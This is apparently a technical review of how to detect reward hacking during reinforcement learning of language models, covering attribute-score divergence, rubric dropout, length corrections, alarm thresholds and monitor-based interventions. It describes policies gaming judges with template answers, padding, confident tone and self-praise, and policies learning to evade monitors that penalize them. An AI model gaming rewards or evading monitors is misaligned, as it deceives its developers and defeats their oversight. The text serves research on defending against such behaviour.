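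A cosine between directions is not a correlation between scores, which also depends on how the features vary from answer to answer. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, the correlation between two heads is

$$\rho_{kl} = \frac{w_k^{\top}\Sigma\, w_l}{\sqrt{w_k^{\top}\Sigma\, w_k \; w_l^{\top}\Sigma\, w_l}}$$

The correlation between the scores of heads k and l equals the cosine between w_k and w_l only if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Nobody appears to have published the correlations among ArmoRM's 19 heads, although anyone can download the model and compute them.

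Nadaf also compared answers that differed only in tone or layout. ArmoRM gave higher rewards to confident wording and to headings and bullet points, while Skywork-Reward gave lower rewards to both. Each test used just two pairs of answers and recorded only the total reward, so the results are weak evidence that such traits raise the scores from many of ArmoRM's heads at once.

Scores from a judge model can also move together, even though the judge has no separate heads. Psychologists call it the halo effect when a human rater's overall impression influences the ratings of individual qualities. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) applied factor analysis, which looks for hidden variables behind correlated scores, to 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. The scores for correctness (loading 0.81), completeness (0.84) and style (0.81) all depended strongly on the same factor, while those for conciseness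 (−0.10) and safety (0.10) hardly depended on it. With such a judge, the correctness and style scores should therefore diverge little from each other and more from the conciseness score.

Correlated scores don't prove a halo effect, because good answers tend to be good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by having 12 judge models score several traits of student essays. The raw correlations between traits ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. After a statistical adjustment for the real quality of the essays, the correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. For trained human raters, it was close to zero on one set of essays, but in another comparison they showed more halo than most of the judges. The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the judge, the essays and the method.

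*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has judges mark one criterion at a time in its main experiments, partly to avoid halo effects. This is impractical for many training runs, since a rubric with 30 criteria would require 30 judge calls for every answer.

### Template answers in Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout* is the best-documented case of a policy that satisfied nearly every criterion while its answers got worse. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, marked all the criteria for an answer in one call. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the far more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy on prompts outside the training set. The medical test used 1,000 prompts from HealthBench-Hard. The science test used only the 368 ResearchQA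 test prompts that never occur in training, because the science training prompts also came from ResearchQA.

In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the gold score and the training judge's score rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

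The table shows all three model sizes and two treatments that removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step. All figures except the peak are averages over steps 400 to 600. In-domain reward is the training judge's score on the training prompts, using the full rubric.

| Model and subject | Peak gold score, nothing dropped | Gold score, nothing dropped | Gold score, 30% dropped | Gold score, 50% dropped | In-domain reward, nothing dropped |
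|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% | 98.0% |
| 8B, science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% | 94.8% |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9% | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% | 96.9% |
| 4B, science | 63.2% | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% | 96.2% |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8% | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% | 97.2% |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3% | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% | 92.7% |

The training rubrics help explain why the template answers from late in training scored well. One medical prompt asks at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Some of its 16 criteria call for a section with a particular title, a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, an exact phrase, and two medical terms that each appear at least twice. For a science prompt about rolling a die, one criterion requires at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings. A policy can meet many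 such criteria at once by filling headed sections with likely terms, especially since rubrics tend to reward an answer for including particular items.

The criteria also overlap. For the nursemaid's elbow prompt, three concern the upper age limit and four concern the anatomy behind it. Yang and colleagues measured the overlap with 16 answers to each of eight science prompts. Removing a random half of the criteria eliminated only about 20% of the variation in reward among answers to the same prompt, compared with the 50% it would have eliminated if the criteria had been unrelated. A rubric therefore measures fewer separate qualities than it has criteria, and an engineer should merge related criteria before computing a spread.

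The training judge's mistakes almost all favored the policy. At step 600, it passed the 8-billion-parameter model on 87.7% of medical criteria and 89.5% of science criteria, while the gold judge passed it on 48.7% and 46.0%. Errors in one direction can leave the gaps between criteria unchanged, just as an ensemble's members can agree with each other while all overrating the same answer.

When the gold judge's marks are sorted by type of criterion, a clearer pattern emerges. These are its pass rates for the 8-billion-parameter science policies at step 600:

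| Type of criterion | Nothing dropped | 50% dropped | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 41.9% | 55.9% | +14.0 |
| Limitation | 52.4% | 64.8% | +12.4 |
| Impact | 48.9% | 58.0% | +9.1 |
| Example | 59.5% | 63.4% | +3.9 |
| Other | 50.9% | 55.5% | +4.6 |
| Citation | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0 |

Compared with the other policy, the ordinary policy did worst on criteria that require analysis. The paper does not give the training judge's pass rates by type, so we can't tell whether an internal monitor would have shown the same pattern. Overall, the training judge barely distinguished the policies. In both subjects, its pass rates for the two 8-billion-parameter policies trained with dropped criteria were within 1.2 points of its rate for the ordinary policy.

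### Little room for a gap near the maximum

An in-domain reward of 98% limits how far the criteria can diverge. Suppose criteria of one type carry a share s of the total weight, and the average pass rate over all criteria is m. Even if every other criterion always passes, the pass rate for that type cannot be lower than

$$1 - \frac{1-m}{s}$$

When the average pass rate m is 98% and two types of criteria have equal weight, each type must pass at least 96% of the time, so their pass rates can differ by at most 4 percentage points. When m is 88%, they can differ by up to 24 points. The standard deviation of pass rates across individual criteria is at most √(m(1 − m)), which is 14 points when m is 98%. It reaches that maximum only if criteria carrying 2% of the weight always fail and the rest always pass.

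A type of criterion with little weight can still diverge. The average can stay at 98% even if a type with 10% of the weight falls to 80%, or if one with 2% falls to zero. So an engineer should separately plot rare but important criteria, such as those about dangerous advice. A 4-point gap may be measurable if the judge marks thousands of criteria, but an alarm with a threshold set for larger gaps would miss it.

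Each type's change since the start of training also depends on its starting score. If one type rises from 30% to 98% and another from 90% to 98%, their changes differ by 60 points only because the second started near the maximum. The same gap would appear in a run that reached those scores without reward hacking. In the medical runs, the in-domain reward was 98.0% with no criteria dropped and 97.6% with half dropped, although the gold scores differed by almost two points.

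The 98% and the gold scores come from different prompts and rubrics. Yang and colleagues report no gold score for the training prompts, so the policy may have met those rubrics without hacking and failed to generalize to new ones. The evidence of hacking comes from the test prompts, where both judges scored the same answers. The test prompts are also a better place to look for divergence, because the training judge still marked about 12% of their medical criteria as unmet at step 600.

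Attribute heads can run into a similar limit at the top of the rating scale. Coherence ratings averaged 3.30 out of 4 in *HelpSteer* (2023) and 3.64 in HelpSteer2, where their standard deviation was 0.65. A policy that starts at the HelpSteer2 average can gain only 0.55 standard deviations before reaching 4. A linear head can output higher numbers, but its training data contain no ratings above 4. A gap between coherence and helpfulness may therefore only mean that coherence had less room to rise.

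### Dropping and reweighting criteria

Yang and colleagues dropped criteria to make a template less rewarding. At any given step, they dropped the same criteria for all 16 answers to a prompt, so the scores remained comparable, and they always kept at least three criteria. The judge still marked the full rubric, so an engineer can keep monitoring every criterion.

Their argument for why this works starts with δ_k, the difference between an answer's mark on criterion k and the average mark of the 16 answers. With the full rubric, the answer's lead over the group is u = Σ w_kδ_k. If each criterion is dropped with probability f, the lead has mean and variance

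$$\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{drop}}] = (1-f)\,u \qquad\qquad \operatorname{Var}[u_{\text{drop}}] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. When f is 0.5, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Training therefore reinforces a trick less steadily when the trick depends on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this argument as motivation, not an established explanation. The argument also suggests that dropping single criteria is least effective against a template that satisfies many criteria, because the template's lead is spread as widely across criteria as a better answer's.

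They therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording into blocks and kept or dropped each block as a unit. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped 12.5% of the time, compared with 50% when they form a block. Compared with dropping the same share of criteria singly, dropping blocks raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points and reduced the share of criteria that only the training judge accepted by 1.3 to 3.4 points.

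Most of these differences come from single runs, but Yang and colleagues ran each method twice for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine. When they dropped half of the criteria individually, the gold score averaged 26.2% in the first run and 23.1% in the second, compared with 23.2% when they dropped nothing. When they dropped criteria in blocks, it averaged 25.1% and 25.9%. The reported gain of 2.8 points for blocks compares the second runs. In the first runs, dropping criteria individually scored 1.1 points higher than dropping blocks. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest model in science are about twice the 3.1-point difference between the two runs with individual dropping, so chance is a less likely explanation for them.

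For the 8-billion-parameter model in medicine, dropping anywhere from 20% to 50% of the criteria gave a higher gold score than dropping none, but dropping 60% gave a lower one, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters.

Yang and colleagues also tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria that best distinguish the answers to a prompt. Its gold score averaged 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary run, which left the rubric unchanged, and was lower at every checkpoint compared. The share of criteria that only the training judge accepted was 42.2%, against 40.4% for the ordinary run. They suspect that the extra weight went to the criteria that the policy was just learning to exploit. However, they ran only a simplified version of POW3R, and only once, and the 1.2-point difference in gold score is smaller than the difference between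 their repeated runs.

POW3R uses variance across answers, so this result does not show that divergence among criteria is a poor signal. A criterion that a fraction p of the answers meet has variance p(1 − p), which is highest when half of them meet it. A criterion that 2 of 16 answers meet has the same variance as one that 14 meet, although their pass rates are 75 points apart. POW3R would weight these two criteria equally, even though an alarm based on divergence would respond to the gap between them.

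### The case that several attributes prevent hacking

Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy scored on several attributes has to improve on all of them, since a poor answer is unlikely to do well on every one. If they are right, a rise in all the scores would usually mean that the answers are improving.

Their experiments partly support this. In one setting, the reward model's training data and the policy's prompts came from the same source. When PPO optimized an ordinary single-score reward model, the gold score rose slowly and then fall while the proxy reward kept climbing. With their joint model, which has a preference head and several attribute heads, the gold score rose throughout. It also kept rising under best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers per prompt. GPT-4o compared answers from policies trained on the joint model's preference head with answers from policies trained on the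 ordinary reward model. It preferred the joint model's policies in 76% of comparisons with one training dataset and 71% with the other.

The results were less clear when the reward model's training data and the policy's prompts came from different sources. Zhang and colleagues also combined two separately trained reward models, one with a single score and one with attribute scores. The gold score rose steadily with this combination under PPO, but the combination did worse than the single-score model alone under best-of-n sampling, which they explain by the weakness of the attribute model. Scoring more attributes therefore doesn't protect against reward hacking if those scores are inaccurate.

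Padding would also raise the attribute score in these experiments, unless Zhang and colleagues reversed the verbosity scale. The score is a plain average, and in HelpSteer2, which supplied the attribute ratings, a higher verbosity rating means a wordier answer.

### A theorem that links the heads

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the average attribute score cannot fall far behind the preference score. If r_s is the preference head's score and r_1 to r_K are the attribute scores, their Theorem 1 states that for every prompt x and answer y

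$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y) \;\ge\; c\,r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

where c and ε are constants that do not depend on the answer. The theorem assumes that:

- the feature vectors have a maximum length B;
- the features vary in every direction, both in the preference data and in the attribute data;
- the attributes are, in total, not negatively related to preference, which makes c at least zero;
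- training has brought both sets of heads to their best possible linear weights.

The proof also replaces the preference head's usual loss with a squared error.

Both sets of heads read the same features, so the proof can split each attribute score into a multiple of the preference score and a remainder:

$$r_k = \beta_k\, r_s + u_k$$

The constant c is the average of the β_k. Because the features are bounded, the average remainder is at most some ε in size, which gives the lower bound c·r_s − ε. The same step gives an upper bound of c·r_s + ε, so the average attribute score stays within ε of c·r_s.

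Zhang and colleagues conclude that a high preference score ensures respectable quality on the separate attributes. However, the theorem is about the scores the heads give, which can be wrong. The theorem holds for every answer, including one that exploits the reward model.

This is a problem for an alarm based on divergence, though Zhang and colleagues do not discuss it. If c is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, a trick that raises the preference score from 1 to 3 moves the average attribute score from the range 0.3–0.7 to the range 1.3–1.7. An answer that wrongly earns a high preference score must then also score well on the attributes on average. In the extreme case, where every remainder is zero, each attribute score is a rescaled preference score. After standardization, the scores from all heads with a positive β_k would rise by the same amount, and the spread among them would stay at zero.

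If ε is large, the bound is too loose to rule out divergence. The value of ε grows with the remainders of the attribute heads, meaning the parts that do not line up with the preference head, and is also large when the preference data hardly vary in some direction. The theorem gives no typical value for ε, but an engineer can measure the remainders directly by regressing each attribute score on the preference score over the reference policy's answers. A head with a small remainder adds little to an alarm.

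One of the experiments provides weak evidence that the remainders are small in practice. Zhang and colleagues cite the theorem to explain why policies trained on the preference head alone did about as well as those trained on the average of all the heads. If they are right, the attribute scores added little information to the preference score, and a divergence statistic would also have little to detect. But the two rewards could have performed equally well for other reasons, and the experiment did not track the attribute scores separately.

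### Removing a shared trait from the scores

If one known trait raises every score, developers can try to subtract it, as Wang and colleagues do with ArmoRM's verbosity correction:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

Here λ_i is the multiple that removes the rank correlation between r_i and verbosity on UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated answers. If ordinary correlation were used instead, λ_i would be the slope of a line fitted to r_i against verbosity.

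When all the scores rise together, the correction can reveal a gap between them. In the earlier three-head example, helpfulness, correctness and verbosity rose by 1.2, 1.1 and 1.3 in run B. If helpfulness and correctness each have a baseline correlation of 0.8 with verbosity, subtracting 0.8 × 1.3 leaves them with rises of only 0.16 and 0.06. The extra length alone would then predict nearly all of the apparent improvement. The corrected scores would look the same if the longer answers really were better, so the gap is a reason to read some of the answers but doesn't prove reward hacking.

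The correction also depends on the reference data. Suppose the helpfulness score in that data rises by 0.5 per unit of verbosity, so λ is 0.5. If the policy learns a kind of padding that raises helpfulness by 0.9 per unit of verbosity, the corrected score still rises by 0.4, and the other attribute scores may keep similar gains. The correction does not remove gains from traits that the verbosity head does not measure, such as a confident tone.

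Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, build the separation into the reward model's training. Their model has a quality head and a length head on shared features, and the sum of the two scores has to predict which answer people preferred. An additional loss pushes the length information into one head:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = |\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

Here r_Q and r_L are the two heads' scores, L is the answer's length in tokens, and ρ is the correlation within a training batch. Another term pushes the two heads' weight vectors toward orthogonality. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head.

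On test data, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.422 for an ordinary reward model to 0.008 for the quality head, while accuracy in predicting preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Some length bias remained. The quality head matched people's preferences 82.4% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but only 45.4% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. The ordinary model matched 39.3% of the time when the shorter answer was preferred. At equal length, GPT-4 generally rated policies trained with the quality head higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model.

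Chen and colleagues discard the length head before reinforcement learning, but an engineer could keep it for monitoring. If the length score rose while the quality score stayed flat, that would be a clear divergence within the reward model. The direct effect of length on the quality head should be small. Nobody appears to have tested this use of the length head.

Zhang and colleagues later tested ODIN with a smaller model, no drift penalty, and policy prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data. The gold score rose modestly under best-of-n sampling but fell during PPO. They conclude that correcting for length alone does not prevent reward hacking. A policy that gains little from length can still exploit headings, stock phrases or a confident tone. A developer would have to identify each of these before training a head to isolate it.

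## Setting the threshold, testing the alarm and acting on it

An engineer can learn little from an attribute spread of 0.4 without knowing how large the spread gets in runs that go well. To use divergence as an alarm, the engineer needs a threshold and some evidence of how often the alarm is right and how early it goes off.

### The normal range of the signal

The easiest baseline to measure is the noise in the reference policy's own answers. With Miao and colleagues' 1% outlier cutoff, about four of every 400 ordinary answers should be outliers, and ten or more would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of checks. The cutoff assumes that the features follow a normal distribution, so it is safer to check it on a fresh batch of the reference policy's answers.

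This baseline is too strict for monitoring a whole run, because successful training also changes the policy. Attribute scores that improve at different speeds will move further apart than resampling the same policy could explain. An alarm based on sampling noise alone would therefore go off in nearly every useful run. The engineer needs a baseline from earlier runs that used the same reward model and similar prompts, and that a held-out judge or human reviewers found healthy.

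A simple method is to set the threshold at the highest value the signal reached in any healthy run. If a new healthy run is comparable to the n old ones, each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to contain the highest value, so the chance of a false alarm is 1/(n + 1). That is 9% with ten healthy runs and 5% with nineteen. The method works for any noise distribution, and checkpoints need not be independent.

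Finding comparable runs is harder. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) logged 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems and found that the learning rate, the number of answers per prompt and the order of the prompts all affected how soon hacking took over. The timing varied even between repeats of the same recipe. When they used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset in five other runs of it, the prediction was off by 24% on average. One or two healthy runs are therefore a poor guide to the normal range.

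Smoothing reduces noise but delays the signal. Averaging the latest m checkpoints reduces independent noise by a factor of √m and lags a steady trend by (m − 1)/2 checkpoints. With m = 5 and a check every 20 steps, the noise falls by more than half and the signal lags by 40 steps.

### The cost of repeated checks

A false-alarm rate of 1% per check sounds safe, but a run contains many checks. With 30 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

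$$1 - 0.99^{30} = 0.26$$

Keeping the chance of a false alarm over the whole run at 5% would require a rate of 0.17% per check. Watching several statistics raises that chance, and with four independent statistics at 30 checkpoints, a 1% rate per check gives a 70% chance of at least one false alarm.

Requiring two high readings in a row helps a great deal:

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm in 30 independent checks |
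|---|---|
| One reading above a level that 1% of healthy readings exceed | 26% |
| Two in a row above that level | 0.3% |
| Two in a row above a level that 5% of healthy readings exceed | 6.7% |

The last rule has a lower threshold than the first and still gives far fewer false alarms, but it needs one more checkpoint before it can trigger. The real reduction in false alarms will be smaller than the one in the table. Neighboring checkpoints have similar policies, answer the same prompts and share data in their smoothed values, so one high reading makes another more likely. The engineer should run the complete rule, including smoothing, on the healthy runs and count how many runs trigger it.

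### Recall, false alarms and base rates

The run is the natural unit for testing an alarm. Recall is the share of hacking runs in which the alarm goes off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs in which it does. Lead time is the onset step minus the alarm step, so it is negative when the alarm goes off after onset. These figures should be considered together, because an alarm that goes off at step 1 of every run has perfect recall and the longest possible lead time, but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

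How far to trust an alarm also depends on how common hacking is. Suppose hacking occurs in 20 of 100 runs, and the alarm has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. It will go off in 16 of the hacking runs and 8 of the 80 healthy ones, so a third of its alarms are false. If hacking occurs in only 2 of 100 runs, the same alarm gives an average of 1.6 true alarms and 9.8 false ones, so about six in seven are false.

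The share of runs that hack varies widely with the setup. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that every unmonitored run hacked when the coding problems were hard, but only 60% did when the problems were easier. If every run in a test set hacks, no alarm can be false, so the test can't measure the false-alarm rate.

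### Training runs with a planted bias

Measuring lead time requires runs in which someone knows when the hacking began. CHERRL, a test environment from Wang, Hao and colleagues, makes this possible by using a judge with a known bias. One judge scores each answer against a rubric, which gives the clean score, and the biased judge adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds a particular feature. The four features were certain words, a rigid format, a blessing or friendly closing, and self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two data sets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. Six of the eight settings led to hacking.

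Their rule for the onset combines two measurements. The reward gap G(t) is the average reward minus the average clean score at step t. The shortcut prevalence M(t) is the percentage of high-scoring answers that contain the planted feature, according to fixed text-matching rules. After averaging both over five steps, they define the onset as

$$t_{\text{onset}} = \min\{t : G(t) \ge \Delta \ \text{ and } \ M(t) \ge m\}$$

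They tried gap thresholds Δ of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with prevalence thresholds m of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. They used the most common onset among the 12 combinations as the reference onset, and the earliest and latest as its interval. The bonus is always 0.5, so a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of answers earned the bonus, and the two conditions measure much the same thing. The bonus can also lift an answer with a clean score of only 0.49 into the high-scoring group, which begins at 0.99.

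The table shows two detectors' estimates for the six runs. One detector is an agent that reads the training log, and the other is a monitor that samples the log at fixed steps.

| Data set and bias | Onset (interval) | Odds ratio | Agent's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 75 | No alarm |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 86 | No alarm |
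| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 454 | No alarm |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 482 | 332 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and a ratio below 1 means it was more common in unsuccessful answers. The policy was slowest to exploit self-praise, which appeared mostly in unsuccessful answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that when a feature tends to appear in successful answers, training reinforces it along with whatever made those answers successful. A feature that appears mostly in unsuccessful answers gets little of this reinforcement, so the policy needs more exploration to discover that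 the feature earns reward.

The pattern is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both bonus sizes, the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the word bias on HealthBench, but hacking began at least about 185 steps later. The two data sets may not be comparable.

If the explanation is right, a policy first finds the biases that accompany real quality, so attribute scores may well rise together while the hack is taking hold. Their divergence would then give little early warning. There is also little time to catch the hack, since an engineer who checks every 20 steps, as Yang and colleagues did, would get only three readings before an onset at step 68.

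### Finding the onset from the log

The agent that Wang, Hao and colleagues built is given the step number, prompt, answer, rubric and total reward, but not the clean score or the bonus. It reads samples from early and late in the run, forms a hypothesis about the trick, measures how common the trick is at different steps, and narrows down when it began to spread. Its errors total 120 steps over the six runs, 82 of them from the format bias. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs had total errors of 198 to 420 steps.

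The agent estimated when a hack began from complete logs, which included what happened afterward. Its estimate of step 454 for an onset at step 460 therefore does not amount to six steps of advance warning. The analysis cost about five cents per run, so a developer could repeat it at every checkpoint on the log so far, but repeated false alarms would then become a concern.

The fixed monitor, a language model that judged three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. It missed the same three when it was also shown the total reward. A friendly closing looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when someone notices that nearly every answer now has one. This supports measuring attribute scores against a baseline instead of judging each checkpoint alone.

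In the VerInstruct self-praise run, the fixed monitor placed the onset 146 steps too early. It may have detected the first signs of the hack, or raised a false alarm that happened to fall in a hacking run. Tests on healthy runs would help to distinguish these, but the evaluation included none. The two settings in which the policy never exploited the bias could serve as controls, as could the two runs that Wang, Hao and colleagues trained without added bias. Even if none of these four controls triggered an alarm, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate would reach 60%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 healthy runs without an alarm.

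The lead time also depends on how the onset is defined. In the format run, an alarm at step 383 would be 82 steps late by the reference onset but 60 steps early by the strictest of the 12 rules. Anyone who reports a lead time should therefore report it for several definitions of the onset.

### Avoiding a circular test

Testing divergence among reward components on CHERRL would be circular. The reward has two components, the clean score and the bonus, and the onset rule already requires the total reward to separate from the clean score. An alarm that monitors those components would therefore detect the onset by definition. Hiding only the bonus is not enough, because it can be recovered by subtracting the clean score from the total. The clean judge's marks on separate criteria would also make this possible, since they add up to the clean score.

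A fairer test would add the bonus to one attribute of a multi-attribute reward, such as correctness, and give the monitor only the attribute scores, with the bonus included. The experimenter would define the onset of hacking from the text of the answers alone. Repeating the test with the bonus spread evenly over all attributes would measure how often the alarm misses an error shared by all the attributes. Nobody appears to have run either version.

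Deng and colleagues avoid part of the problem in their 325 runs by defining the onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers hack, without reference to reward components. However, those hacks exploit loopholes in coding tests. Using the runs for this purpose would require scoring the logged answers with attribute heads that did not supply the training reward.

### Stopping when a held-out score falls

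*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually good detection figures. Its rule stops a training job after two consecutive declines in an evaluation score that training does not optimize, and keeps the best earlier checkpoint. The paper compares this rule with one that stops when the training loss levels off and one that stops every job of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at 65% of its planned length.

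| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two declines in the evaluation score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every RLHF job at 65% | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

Precision here is the share of stopped jobs that were hacking. The loss did poorly because it leveled off at about the same time in hacking and healthy jobs.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues simulated the training jobs for this test by generating curves from formulas, without training any language models. In 60% of the RLHF jobs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest it kept rising, apart from random noise. A rule that looks for declines should do well on such data. Real runs can be much less clear, as in the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, where the panel's score barely fell after its peak. Zhang,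 Sun and colleagues say the main thing missing is testing on real training records.

The reported false-alarm rate also appears slightly too low. The paper describes it as the rate among healthy RLHF jobs, but a rule that stops every such job would then have a rate of 100%, not the reported 64.5%. The denominator apparently includes other kinds of fine-tuning jobs, in which the simulation never introduced hacking. Among healthy RLHF jobs alone, the rate would be about 2.3%.

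The simulation is still useful for comparing settings. Stopping after a single decline ended 127 jobs, at least 35 of them healthy, while waiting for four declines ended two jobs. With noise of 0.05 in the evaluation score, recall fell to 89% and the false-alarm rate rose to 7%. With noise of 0.12, recall was 70% and the false-alarm rate was 14%.

The rule can go off only after the evaluation score has peaked, so its lead time is always negative. It saved 24.1% of the planned computation with an evaluation after every 5% of training, 9.9% with one after every 15%, and 0.7% with one after every 30%. An attribute alarm would have to go off earlier than the rule does to be worth adding, but Zhang, Sun and colleagues did not simulate attribute scores.

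### A correlation that never fell

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tracked a different signal in a real run. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding citations, legal jargon and length but not correctness. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, almost entirely because the model stopped giving an answer in the required form. Its responses grew to the 256-token limit, which probably cut off many of the answers, since the prompt asked for the answer on the last line.

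Their signal was the correlation between the reward and correctness over the latest 128 responses, or about four training steps. They expected it to be near 1 for a sound reward and to drop toward zero or below when the policy began to exploit the reward. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50.0% at step 15 to 44.0% at step 30 and 33.3% at step 45 of 476.

The correlation gave no usable lead time. Sahoo and Shenk computed it only after the run, and it stayed near zero throughout, so no drop could have triggered an alarm. With 128 responses, chance alone can move a correlation of zero anywhere between about −0.17 and 0.17, which is enough to explain many of its dips below zero. An alarm set to go off below 0.5, for example, would have gone off at the start. It would have correctly flagged a problem with the reward, but an engineer could have found that problem before training by checking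 whether the reward favored correct answers from the reference policy.

Another of their signals shows the danger of taking the baseline from the run itself. The Regret Gap subtracts a multiple of the gain in correctness from the gain in reward. Sahoo and Shenk chose the multiple from the first 10% of training, assuming that reward and correctness still moved together then. But accuracy fell by 17 points during that period, which covers about the first 47 steps.

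The reward components separated during the run. By the end, length had risen by 1.84 standard deviations, jargon by 0.73 and citations by 0.56, although length had the smallest weight. An alarm on their spread might have gone off, but Sahoo and Shenk do not report when the gap opened, and they ran the experiment only once. Because all three components rose and none measured correctness, the gap would have shown that length had risen most, but not that the answers were disappearing.

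### Responding to an alarm

The best response depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, H the harm from continuing a hacking run, and L the loss from stopping a healthy one. Stopping is the better choice than continuing if

$$pH > (1-p)L$$

In the example with 16 true and 8 false alarms, p is 2/3, so stopping the run makes sense if H is more than half of L. If only 2% of runs hack, H must be at least about six times L to justify stopping. Most alarms should therefore lead to a less disruptive check first.

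**Inspecting samples** is the natural first step. The log-reading agent's successful searches suggest comparing answers from early and late checkpoints, naming the suspected trick, counting how often it appears at a few steps in between, and then looking closely at the period when it spread. Reading only the first and last checkpoints is not enough. In one development test, an agent that did this placed an onset at step 631 instead of step 116. Inspection can also show that the developers intended the change behind the gap, such as a fall in verbosity.

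**Stronger grading** helps when the samples are ambiguous. A held-out judge can grade the suspect answers and some from before the alarm, and the exploitation rate or the self-internalization gap can provide further evidence. Suppose this second check confirms 90% of true alarms and 10% of false ones. Of the 24 alarms, it would confirm about 14 true ones and one false one, so roughly 95% of confirmed alarms would be true. This assumes that the alarm and the second check make unrelated mistakes. A judge that rewards the same tricks as the attribute heads would wrongly clear many hacking runs.

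If the hack is real, developers can limit the damage by returning to an earlier checkpoint, provided they saved checkpoints often enough. They should use the held-out score to choose the checkpoint, because a small attribute spread can also come from a hack that raises every score. Resuming with the same reward will probably lead to the same hack, perhaps at a different step. Changing the training recipe can delay it. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to choose the order of training problems, and training with the chosen orders ran 96.6% longer before hacking took over.

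**Repairing the reward** deals with the cause. Once inspection identifies the trick, developers can close a loophole, rewrite a criterion, retrain a head on examples of the trick, or drop criteria at random so that a template earns less reward. These changes alter the attribute scores, so the old baseline and threshold no longer apply. **Stopping training for good** is reasonable when nobody can find a repair or the best saved checkpoint is already good enough.

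### How optimization wears out an alarm

If developers add the divergence measure to the reward as a penalty instead of having people respond to it, the measure itself comes under optimization pressure, and a high or low value stops meaning what it used to. The same happens if they use it as a signal for early stopping. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn against relying on measures used in these ways.

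Suppose a trick raises the helpfulness score to 1.2 while the correctness score is only 0.1. The average is 0.65 and the spread is 0.55. If the policy also learns confident wording that raises the correctness score to 1.1 without making anything more correct, the average rises to 1.15 and the spread falls to 0.05. The confident wording adds 0.5 to the reward if the reward is the average, but 1.0 if it is the average minus the spread, so the penalty doubles the incentive to hide the gap.

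Experiments with other monitors show that this sometimes happens. Wong and colleagues penalized answers that a monitor flagged, and the policies learned to evade the monitor. The monitors' accuracy before training did not reliably predict their accuracy during training. Judges not used in training also became less accurate on the resulting answers, so keeping a judge out of the reward does not fully protect it. When Wong and colleagues instead dropped flagged answers from training, the policies did not learn to disguise their internal activity from monitors that read it. However, the policies could still exploit hacks that those monitors had missed from the start.

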